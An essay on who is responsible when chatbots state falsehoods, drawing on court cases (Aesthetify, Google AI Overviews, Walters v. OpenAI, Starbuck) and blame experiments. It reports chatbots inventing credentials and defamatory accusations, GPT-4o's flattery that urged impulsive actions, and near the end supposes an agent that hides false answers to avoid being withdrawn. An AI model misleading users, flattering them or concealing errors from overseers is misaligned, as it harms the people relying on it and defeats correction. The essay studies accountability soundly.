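A German case comes closer to the refund example. In April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic practice, whether the practice's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot falsely said they were and offered an appointment. In response to further questions, it gave two specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the practice to stop making these claims.

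The practice said that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it. It also pointed out that its own texts, which the chatbot drew on, did not contain the mistake. The court replied that the chatbot was merely a technical means by which the practice communicated with customers. After a warning letter, the practice had switched the chatbot off and then fixed the error with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". The court concluded from this that the practice had enough control over the chatbot's output.

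The court didn't need to find the practice careless, but it added that the practice would have lost on that basis too. People considering cosmetic treatment are bound to ask about qualifications, and it was obvious that a chatbot might invent an answer. The problem was also easy to fix, so the practice should have fixed it before the launch. This reasoning closely resembles the moral test of knowledge, control and cost. The law departs from that test by treating the outside contractor's mistakes as the practice's own. Morally, a practice that had chosen a good contractor and asked it to test such questions would deserve much less blame.

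The judgment isn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the practice may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to fixed text.

Even if a chatbot were a responsible agent, its deployer would not be excused. A clerk is a responsible agent, but his employer still has to answer for sending him out untrained. The deployer would have a stronger excuse if the chatbot ran its own business. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan in Delaware to give legal personhood to firms that run autonomously. But if the travel company hired such a firm to answer its customers, it would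 still have chosen the firm and invited customers to trust it.

### "Users were warned"

In January 2026, a Google search for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview accused the publisher of dubious practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted the publisher and a subsidiary an interim injunction against most of these claims.

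Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check an overview by following its links. The court held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Hamm court had similarly reasoned that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it thought customers distrusted chatbots.

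Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, quotes a line below Google's results that warns people AI can make mistakes and asks them to double-check. The Munich court found no such warning in the overviews it examined, so its ruling doesn't settle whether a prominent one would have helped. Boyd thinks a general warning does little. He imagines a friend who confidently gives him directions to a restaurant, adds that he is only human, and says Boyd should have double-checked when the directions turn out to be completely wrong. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology, because anyone seriously worried about being wrong would have withdrawn the directions or never given them.

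Warnings mattered much more in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Gibson Dunn (2025), OpenAI's law firm, describes it as the first case of its kind against an AI developer. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The ABA Journal reports that a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

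*AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any damage. On the first ground, the test under Georgia law is whether people could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things. He found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false (Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*), and he never published it.

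The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Walters sought damages over a false statement that one wary reader saw, under a law that requires fault. The publisher sought an order to stop Google from telling the public something false, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order. The Georgia court's reasoning would help OpenAI less if the reader had never used a chatbot.

Neither court addressed quite the moral question. If OpenAI had been careless about its system's output on real people, it would have been careless whether or not Riehl believed the answer. A warning can shift some responsibility to the person who reads it, because she can act on it, but not to Walters, who had agreed to nothing and had no way to check the answers ChatGPT gave strangers about him. The warning protects him only if it makes readers less likely to believe or repeat the accusation.

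The institute AEI welcomes the Georgia outcome because it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults, and quotes terms in which OpenAI tells users to evaluate its output for accuracy. But such terms are easy to write and don't identify which answers are risky. A notice that the refund chatbot gets deadlines wrong one time in ten would have been far more useful to customers, though it would also have led them to question why the company let the chatbot answer such questions.

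### "We only pass on what others wrote"

Google's other defence in Munich was that an overview, like a list of search results, merely shows what other people have written. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, an ordinary search engine is liable for the pages it lists only after somebody has notified it of an obvious violation. Courts made this exception because nobody could use the internet without search engines, and a search engine can't investigate every page it finds.

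The Munich court refused to extend the exception to overviews. The disputed overviews reworded material, arranged it under new headings and included advice for readers. Above all, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different company and didn't mention the publisher. Google could have compared the overviews with their sources without contacting anyone. Without overviews, people can still use the links to find their way around the internet.

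Google would have had a stronger defence, at least morally, if an overview had accurately repeated a false newspaper report, because the newspaper would have made the mistake and Google would have had less reason to notice it. But Google would still bear more responsibility for an overview that read "the firm cheats its customers" than for one that read "three anonymous reviewers accuse the firm of cheating". Some of the disputed claims may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had made them its own by rewording them.

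The court also worried that nobody would be answerable if it accepted the defence. The publisher couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages over something they hadn't said, and Google would have had to act only when a violation was obvious. This is a good reason to make Google liable, but it doesn't show that Google deserved blame.

MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in mid-June that Google was contesting the Munich decision, and in July Boyd wrote that it was planning to appeal. Vetrugno cites similar rulings from two other German courts. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI overviews under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. The appeal in the Aesthetify case may let the Federal Court of Justice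 decide how far this reasoning goes.

### "We did not know"

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, says Google's AI has told people falsehoods about him since 2023, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements, all made on or after 14 August.

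On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not find that Google had done anything wrong; she had to take Starbuck's factual allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, describe Delaware's rules at this stage as unusually permissive. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which the two sides obtain evidence from each other.

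Some of the allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. Starbuck says it told him it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he himself says routinely gets the facts about him wrong. Adams allowed both allegations to stand for now. The chatbot's statements look like weak evidence, because chatbots don't normally have access to records that would support such claims, and the suspiciously exact figure may be another false output.

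The letters matter more. Because Starbuck is a public figure, American law requires him to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. According to Adams, he might do so by showing that the letters identified the false statements and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. In the Georgia case, by contrast, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Adams left Google's disclaimers for later because nobody had yet shown which users saw them.

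A company's moral position also changes once someone complains. It could already foresee that its chatbot would make errors of some type at some rate, but now it knows about a particular falsehood, and each day it waits does more harm. If the travel company's refund conversations are spread evenly over a year, five or six customers a day rely on the wrong deadline and lose $200 each. The Munich publisher complained to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google asked for more information 22 days later, on 24 February. The same delay at the travel company would cost about 120 customers a total of roughly $24,000.

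A complaint doesn't prove that an answer is false, and some people will complain about answers that are true but embarrassing. A company that receives a complaint therefore needs to investigate, which may take time. It may also find a falsehood harder to remove from a general-purpose model than from a web page, since the model can produce the same claim in other words. But Aesthetify switched its chatbot off immediately, and other deployers can at least block a topic while they investigate.

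The legal test is sometimes more lenient than the moral one. Google might be blameworthy for carelessness about Starbuck's reputation without meeting the standard of actual malice, which American courts set high to protect public debate. A plaintiff must also prove what particular people knew. If complaints went to lawyers who never spoke to engineers, perhaps nobody with the power to correct an answer would know it was false. That might help the company in court, but morally it would be a further fault, because the company decides where complaints go.

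### When relying on an answer is careless

Someone who could explain a refund policy clearly and in detail had usually read it, so a fluent answer used to be some evidence of a correct one. It is now much weaker evidence, because a language model can write just as clearly about a policy it has never seen. The Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's claim that customers know this and check what chatbots tell them. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, though it relied on its own judgment rather than a survey.

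Whether a customer ought to check depends on what is at stake and how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose she plans to claim on day 45, so a wrong answer would cost her $200, and looking up the written terms would take 25 cents' worth of her time. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, she should expect to lose $20 by not checking. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the expected loss is 20 cents and checking isn't worth the trouble. Checking breaks even at an error rate of one in 800.

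But she didn't know the error rate, and the company could have found it out. If she assumed a company's official chatbot was about as reliable as a good clerk, she made a reasonable mistake. She would have less excuse if she had asked twice and got two different deadlines, or if the question had been about a drug dose. Riehl had even better reasons for doubt, and he did check.

Scale is another reason not to put much of the fault on users. If all one million customers looked up the terms, they would spend $250,000 worth of time to prevent $400,000 of losses. The company could have prevented nearly all of those losses in an afternoon. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and saw this as a reason to make that party pay. His argument is about efficient rules rather than blame, since the cheapest avoider may not have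 known there was a harm to avoid, but in this case the company should have known.

Users can also be careless with other people's interests. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a lawsuit in which LTL LED says that a Google tool falsely reported that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Customers then cancelled contracts, and LTL LED wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. A customer who cancelled a large contract without asking the company about the report was arguably careless towards it, even though Google's tool had misled the customer.

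### When passing an answer on makes it one's own

A customer who tells her sister "the chatbot says you have 60 days" is accurately reporting its answer. If she says only "you have 60 days", she is making the claim herself, and her sister can ask how she knows. The Munich court applied a similar distinction to Google, asking whether a sensible reader looking at the whole page would think that Google had taken responsibility for the content.

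Attributing a false claim to a chatbot doesn't always excuse the person who repeats it. Suppose Riehl had published an article that said "According to ChatGPT, Walters embezzled money". He would have reported the output accurately, but also spread a serious accusation that he had good reason to doubt. How carefully someone should check a claim depends on how much harm it could do and how many people will hear it. The customer should check the deadline more carefully before posting it on a travel forum with 50,000 readers than before telling her sister.

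*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2023) argues that people who use AI to produce text deserve less credit for good results than if they had done the work themselves, but can still deserve blame for bad ones. Credit usually requires an achievement, while a lack of reasonable care is enough for blame. Suppose a travel writer has a chatbot write 50 guides to refund rules and publishes them unread. She deserves little praise if all 50 are right, because she contributed hardly any skill or effort, but if one is wrong and costs readers money, we blame her for not checking it.

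This asymmetry is older than AI. A minister who reads a speech someone else wrote gets only modest credit for its eloquence and most of the blame if its figures are wrong. Language models make such cases much more common, since anyone can now publish 50 guides in an afternoon. The asymmetry also depends on how reliable the system is. If a chatbot made fewer mistakes than a careful expert, publishing its guides unread might no longer be careless, and the writer would deserve neither much credit nor much blame. A writer who checked all 50 against the original terms would deserve credit for checking them.

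### Speaker or tool, whichever suits

Boyd accuses technology companies of treating their systems as responsible speakers or as mere tools, whichever helps them at the time. In Munich, Google said that its AI only conveys what other people have written. Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, argued in an American case about a teenager's suicide that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In copyright cases, companies have said that a model learns from books much as a person does and produces something new.

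Boyd thinks this leaves the companies with a dilemma. If their systems are like beings that create and speak, they do more than reproduce other people's content, and the companies must take responsibility for what the systems say. If the systems only reproduce content, the original authors may be responsible for it, but then the companies are using those authors' work without transforming it and owe them payment. Schneier and Sanders similarly complain that internet companies claim to be carriers, like a telephone company, or publishers, like a newspaper, whichever is more convenient.

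The companies could reply that Google and Character Technologies are different firms, and that lawyers may offer a court alternative arguments. A better defence is that the cases raise different questions, and that a company can treat its system as a tool in all of them. A film projector isn't a speaker, but a ban on showing a film can still violate free speech. A computer program can turn a million books into a searchable index, which is a new use of them, without learning as a person does. So a company could consistently say that it speaks through this tool, and that training it on books transforms them because of what people can do with the result.

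With this defence, the company can answer the charge of inconsistency, but it can no longer claim that it was only passing on other people's words. If the company speaks through its chatbot, then the falsehoods the chatbot makes up are the company's own statements, just as "60 days" was the travel company's.

The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement when it decided who was liable. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight against the publisher's reputation because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person had come to hold it. These positions seem compatible, though someone might call them inconsistent. A company can be responsible for a statement because it controls the system that made it, even if it doesn't hold the opinion expressed, whereas an opinion has a special claim to protection partly because somebody believes it.

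## What blaming the AI system achieves

Whether a chatbot deserves blame is a separate question from whether blaming it does any good. Scolding a two-year-old who throws his food may teach him something, although few people think he deserves blame. A dead swindler may deserve a lot of blame, but blaming him can no longer change what he does. So even if the refund chatbot isn't blameworthy, its customers might have some reason to blame it.

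Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we have a reason to blame some AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. Their argument applies to systems that have something like beliefs and goals, as they think many existing systems do. They count open anger as blame, but also silent resentment and calmly ending a friendship.

### What blame can do when the target is a machine

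Altehenger and Menges examine the purposes that blame serves among people and ask which it could also serve with a machine. They reject retribution because it requires blame to hurt its target, and they doubt that blame can hurt current systems. They also deny that hurting the guilty is good in itself.

Blaming a machine could change its behaviour if a supervisor reviewed people's complaints and adjusted the system, or if the system learned from the complaints directly. A well-designed machine might respond better than a person, since it wouldn't suffer from weakness of will or try to shift the blame. But a complaint typed to the refund chatbot changes nothing unless somebody at one of the two firms reads it.

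Protest can serve a purpose even if its target can't understand or respond to it. We condemn American slaveholders who died long ago, for example. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed before the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who protest are standing up for themselves and showing onlookers that they care about safety. They may also start a conversation about what is wrong with the car's priorities, which could make everyone involved better at recognising moral reasons.

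The slaveholders deserved blame, however, so the comparison shows only that the target of blame needn't hear it. Someone who shouted at a runaway lorry would also signal that she cared about pedestrians. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the car, unlike a lorry, has priorities to object to. This is reasonable, but it makes the refund chatbot a poor target for blame, because the evidence that the chatbot cares about anything is weak.

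They also borrow T. M. Scanlon's idea that blaming someone means recognising that he has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to him. If a butler draws up the staff rota carelessly, for example, his employer may give the job to somebody else. If an AI system did the same, its users would stop relying on it and look for another. But people also stop relying on a watch that runs slow, and it seems odd to call that blame.

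An obvious objection is that these benefits would justify blaming things that aren't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges reply that blaming the innocent is normally wrong because it hurts them unfairly, and this reason doesn't apply if blame can't hurt the machine. Their reply addresses unfairness to the machine, but blame can also be inaccurate. A customer who accuses the chatbot of not caring about her is probably treating it as something it isn't. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy.

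They take more seriously the worry that blaming the machine may distract people from the real culprit. They reply that we should sometimes blame only the designer or the company, and that sometimes there is no human culprit. It may also be important to respond at once when the culprit isn't there. If a robot waiter served white customers first, other diners might want to show solidarity with the customers it passed over, before anyone could reach the manufacturer. None of these replies gives much reason to blame the refund chatbot, since the travel company is at fault and its name is on the website.

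### Whether the company gets less of the blame

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) examined 36 studies and concluded that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. Human-like behaviour encourages this, and so can the setting. The review often relied on indirect signs such as blame, because a direct measure of perceived moral agency is recent. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), participants held a self-driving Tesla more responsible for harm than any other AI system in the study, and rated it about the same as a chimpanzee.

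People could blame an AI system a little without blaming the company any less. Joo (2024) tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* by describing the same system plainly to some participants and as if it were a person to others. In one experiment, 101 people read about a system that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. In the human-like version, the system was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the system, its programmer, the company, the company's AI management team and the government.

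In another experiment, 163 people read about a system that had put high-status people first for vaccines or had censored important news. This time they rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

| Average blame | Plain description | Human-like description |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, share of 100% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company, share of 100% | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI system, rated 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
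| Company, rated 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

When participants had to divide 100% of the blame, they gave more to the AI system if it was human-like (d = 0.35, a fairly small effect) and less to the company (d = −0.34). The evidence for the company's smaller share is weak, with a p-value of 0.045 on a one-sided test, or about 0.09 on a two-sided one. When participants rated each party separately, they rated the company slightly higher if the system was human-like, though this difference could be due to chance.

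Rating each party's blame separately seems closer to how moral blame works, since blame isn't a fixed quantity. Requiring people to divide blame into shares is more like asking a jury to divide damages, and it guarantees that any increase in the machine's share reduces someone else's.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, also used separate ratings, from 0 to 100. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a later experiment with 159 people, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. When the developer had skipped its safety tests, participants blamed the user less than in the version without a developer, but their judgments of the AI system hardly changed.

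In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the system despite knowing that it could attack banks. Participants blamed both the developer and the system, giving them scores of 78 and 49. This counts against simple scapegoating but doesn't rule it out, because Carro and Lagnado didn't compare blame for the developer with and without the AI system as a possible culprit.

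People may blame the AI system more when they can't see what the company did. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, found that participants who didn't notice the manipulation were more likely to hold the model or its users responsible. In a scenario about a chatbot with opaque reasoning, 13 participants blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a related pattern in judgments about AI hiring decisions. People who mentioned the developer or the user when explaining their judgments blamed the AI system less (partial η² = 0.04, a small effect). Thinking about the humans may have made the AI system seem less blameworthy, or people who already blamed it less may have had more reason to mention them.

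These experiments suggest that most people don't excuse a company just because its machine also seems at fault. They are probably more likely to do so if the company gives its chatbot a name and a personality and hides its own decisions. For example, a customer using the travel company's chatbot doesn't see the company's decision not to test it.

### What happens to the machine's share

Under current law, a court can't make a chatbot pay damages, so a juror who blames one must assign that share of the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system couldn't legally bear fault and asked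 them to divide the fault again.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) had given the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They made 97 such judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the system's share went to the victim or the user when the system was no longer an option.

Much of this may be arithmetic, because when one party drops out, the others' combined share has to grow to reach 100%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only cases in which the victim's or the user's share grew more than proportionally, at the company's expense. That left 26 of 95 judgments (27%). One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim and 45% to the user, and lowered the company's share to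 30%.

If jurors treated the refund customers like this victim, raising their share of the fault from 10% to 25%, the customers could recover $60,000 less of their $400,000. But other participants reasoned the opposite way. One gave the system's share to its maker, arguing that if a machine can't be accountable, its creator should bear the burden.

The experiment can't show that blaming the machine first made anyone treat the company more gently, because every participant could blame the machine from the start. A comparison group without that option would help settle the question.

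The case closest to false advice involved a man with kidney problems who followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI system. Participants blamed the system in fewer than 10% of their judgments, and in the second round they put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim. However, the system had recommended seeing a doctor, while the refund customers got no such warning. The researchers also wrote the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Still, people seem ready to blame whoever trusted the AI system. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) criticised the people in its stories for continuing to argue with an AI system when they could have stopped.

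### When a chatbot apologises

Suppose a customer complains to the refund chatbot on day 61, and it replies: "I apologise. I told you 60 days, but the deadline is 30. I'll be more careful in future." *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a full apology. These include an accurate account of what happened, acceptance of responsibility by somebody with the standing to accept it, appropriate feelings such as sorrow, and a commitment to reform. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can be worth having even if it lacks several of these features.

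The chatbot's apology contains an admission, at least in the sense that it gets the facts right, and the customer can show the transcript to the company. But if the chatbot isn't blameworthy, it has no more standing to accept responsibility than a passer-by who apologises for a clerk's mistake. The apology also lacks regret, unless the chatbot feels something or at least cares about what it did.

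The chatbot's promise to be more careful is worse than no promise, because the chatbot doesn't learn from its conversations and the promise is probably another false output. The company could make it true by correcting the chatbot. Amends are easier, since the company could let the chatbot issue refunds. The customer would then get her $200 in the same conversation, although the company would be the one making amends.

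*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that such apologies are bullshit because chatbots only echo what people say. That seems a fair criticism of the regret and the promise, but the corrected deadline is useful even if no one is sorry.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three chatbot mistakes: a wrong reservation time, an invented citation and sexist career advice. Some apologies said only "I'm sorry", some explained the mistake and some expressed sympathy. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy for the sexist advice and had no clear preference for the invented citation. The explanation for the citation was that the chatbot answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. This is also true when the chatbot gets a citation right, so it explains very little about the mistake.

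In the experiment, every apology came with a successful correction, and the user in the story was always satisfied. So the results show which wording people like, not whether they think anybody has answered for the mistake. When the researchers asked how responsible chatbots are for what they do, about 31% of the explanations pointed to the humans behind them. A manager at the travel company could explain why nobody tested the chatbot, regret it and have the error fixed.

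A pleasant apology from the chatbot might even make things worse. If it satisfied half of the customers who would otherwise have rung the call centre, the company would receive half as many complaints and might take longer to find the error. It could avoid this delay by having somebody read the transcripts in which the chatbot apologises.

### Punishment or repair

When a company retrains or withdraws a chatbot after an error, it seems to be repairing the chatbot rather than punishing it. The travel company would have had the same reason to correct the chatbot if it had found the error in testing, before any customer had heard the wrong deadline. That correction would plainly have been a repair, because there would have been no wrong to punish, and it is hard to see why the same correction becomes a punishment later. If one extra line of instructions fixed the problem, nobody would think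 the chatbot had been punished too lightly, as we might well think of a clerk who had cheated customers and only had to attend a short course on refunds.

EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* describes the philosopher Hyungrae Noh's work on a theory by Luciano Floridi that supports this reading. Under that theory, people have a duty to prevent AI systems from causing harm by monitoring and modifying them, and by disconnecting or deleting them when necessary. The purpose of deletion here is more like that of taking a bus with bad brakes off the road than that of an execution. Noh thinks that people share a duty to deal with harm from AI even if nobody intended or expected it. The theory also assigns the duty to prevent harm to AI systems that are autonomous enough, but the refund chatbot is not.

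Real punishment might make more sense for an AI agent with lasting goals. An agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason to avoid whatever led people to withdraw it, so the threat might deter it. But it would also have a reason to hide its false answers, making them harder to correct. The refund chatbot has no such goals, so a court order to switch it off could deter only the travel company, which would have to start paying clerks again.

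## Correcting and compensating errors that reached many people

A man who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith should run after her if he realises his mistake while she is still in sight. Similarly, once the travel company learns that its chatbot has been wrongly telling customers they have 60 days to claim a refund, it has to act whether or not anyone was to blame. It owes future customers a chatbot that gives the right deadline. It also owes a correction to the 100,000 customers who were told 60 days, at least while a correction can still help them, and $200 to each of the 2,000 who lost money.

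The case for repayment is unusually strong because the company kept the money. If the chatbot had said "30", most of the 2,000 would presumably have claimed in time, and the company would have paid them. Repaying them now leaves the company about as well off as if the chatbot had told them the truth. When a chatbot harms people by misstating a drug dose, its deployer usually makes no such gain, so the case for compensation has to rest on fault, or on a rule that makes companies pay even without fault.

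### Detecting and fixing the error

Customers are slow to report this kind of mistake because they don't notice it until they have lost money. Someone who is told she has 60 days to claim is probably pleased, and may give the answer a good rating. The company's refund records are a better place to look. If 500 customers a year used to claim between day 31 and day 60, and 2,500 did so after the chatbot arrived, the company should find out why. The transcripts would show the reason, if they still exist. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days to protect privacy will have destroyed the evidence by the time a misled customer claims on day 45.

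The company can stop the error immediately by blocking refund questions, then look for a permanent fix. If the chatbot was using an old policy document, the company can replace it. If the chatbot misreads the right policy, the company can add an instruction or a fixed reply. Having the developer retrain the model takes longer and may affect other answers. If the chatbot found "60 days" on a travel forum through a web search, retraining may not help.

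A repair is hard to confirm when the chatbot's answers vary from run to run. If its error rate is p, the chance that it answers n test questions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that still got 6% of answers wrong would answer 50 questions in a row correctly about one time in 20, and 6% of a million customers is 60,000 people. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the company needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. A simple program could ask the questions and check each answer for the correct figure.

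The test questions also have to resemble what customers ask. Suppose 5% of the million customers write in Portuguese, and the repair doesn't work in that language. A test of 3,000 English questions would find no errors while the chatbot went on misleading 5,000 people a year. The company could reduce this risk by replaying questions from its transcripts, which is another reason to keep some transcripts.

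### Reaching the people who heard it

Correcting the chatbot does nothing for customers who have already heard the wrong deadline. The company also has to find these people, and the obvious way is to search the transcripts. Searching for "60 days" would miss "two months" and "60 dias". A language model could recognise these but would make other mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 900,000 correct conversations, 9,000 customers would get a needless reminder that the deadline is 30 days. That is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of finding more of the people who need the message.

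Searching transcripts intrudes on users' privacy, particularly if people do the reading. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI paying contractors to read users' chats. Many users would object to this even if the purpose was to correct mistakes. Software that looks only for refund deadlines is less intrusive, though the company still has to keep the conversations and know who took part in them. Some customers will have used the chat window without logging in, perhaps before they booked anything, and the company may have no address for them.

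The travel company can avoid most of these problems by writing to everyone with a booking. It can also make the false answer true, which few companies in its position can do. A hospital, for example, can't make a wrong dose safe by changing its policy. The travel company sets the deadline, so it can accept claims up to day 60 from anyone who booked while the chatbot was giving the wrong figure. It then doesn't need to find out which customers received that figure.

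Newspapers can correct mistakes more easily than AI systems because every reader sees the same mistake, while outsiders can't spot one in a private conversation. On 31 December 2016, an edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), it should have said minutes. One reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. A newspaper can spot such a mistake itself or hear about it from any pharmacist who sees the article, and can then print a correction for roughly the same readers.

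A product recall can also reach people whose names the maker doesn't know, because owners can check the batch number on their toasters. A chatbot company could similarly post a notice for anyone who asked about refunds between March and June. But people forget what a chatbot told them, or remember the answer and forget where they got it. The notice works better if users can see their old conversations and the company attaches the correction to the wrong answer.

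False answers also spread when customers repeat them, for example by telling a sister about the 60 days or posting the figure on a forum. The company can reply on the forum, but it can only ask customers to pass the correction on to their families. The forum post is more urgent because other chatbots may find and repeat it.

These duties are weaker for more trivial errors. A developer whose general-purpose chatbot makes millions of mistakes a day can't write to everyone about each of them, and few people would want a message saying that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986, not 1987. If users got such messages constantly, they would ignore the one about a drug dose. It seems reasonable to reserve individual notices for mistakes that could do serious harm and that the user can still do something about.

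### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

OpenAI made one of the largest corrections so far in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users too much. Flattery can mislead people as badly as an invented fact, since calling a reckless plan brilliant gives the user false information about it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful claims.

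OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly and, as in the refund example, made a partial fix before a proper one.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its standard tests looked good, and most of the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training, and it thinks this helped cause the problem. Ratings are therefore unreliable, because they can encourage flattery as well as hide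 it.

OpenAI's notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told the public that the update had been withdrawn and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode mentions telling affected users individually. OpenAI admitted that it had communicated badly, but it was referring to its failure to announce the update or explain it well in the release notes. It promised to describe the known limitations of future updates.

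A public post was probably enough for most users, who had only received too much praise. It was less adequate for someone who had asked on Saturday whether to leave her job and had no reason to read OpenAI's blog. OpenAI could have added a note to every saved conversation from those days saying that it had since withdrawn the model for being too agreeable. Nobody would have had to read the conversations. The note would also have cast doubt on many sound answers, but a little extra doubt seems acceptable when the fault was excessive encouragement.

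### False information about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have false data about themselves corrected or deleted. They can also ask what data an organisation holds on them and where the data came from.

The privacy group noyb has tested these rights with two complaints. The earlier one, which it describes in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't. It could block answers to questions containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him.

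The later complaint is more serious. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it gave the right number and sex of his children and named his home town. ChatGPT stopped producing it after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. noyb argues that the false data may still be in the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to what it publishes. It wants regulators to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

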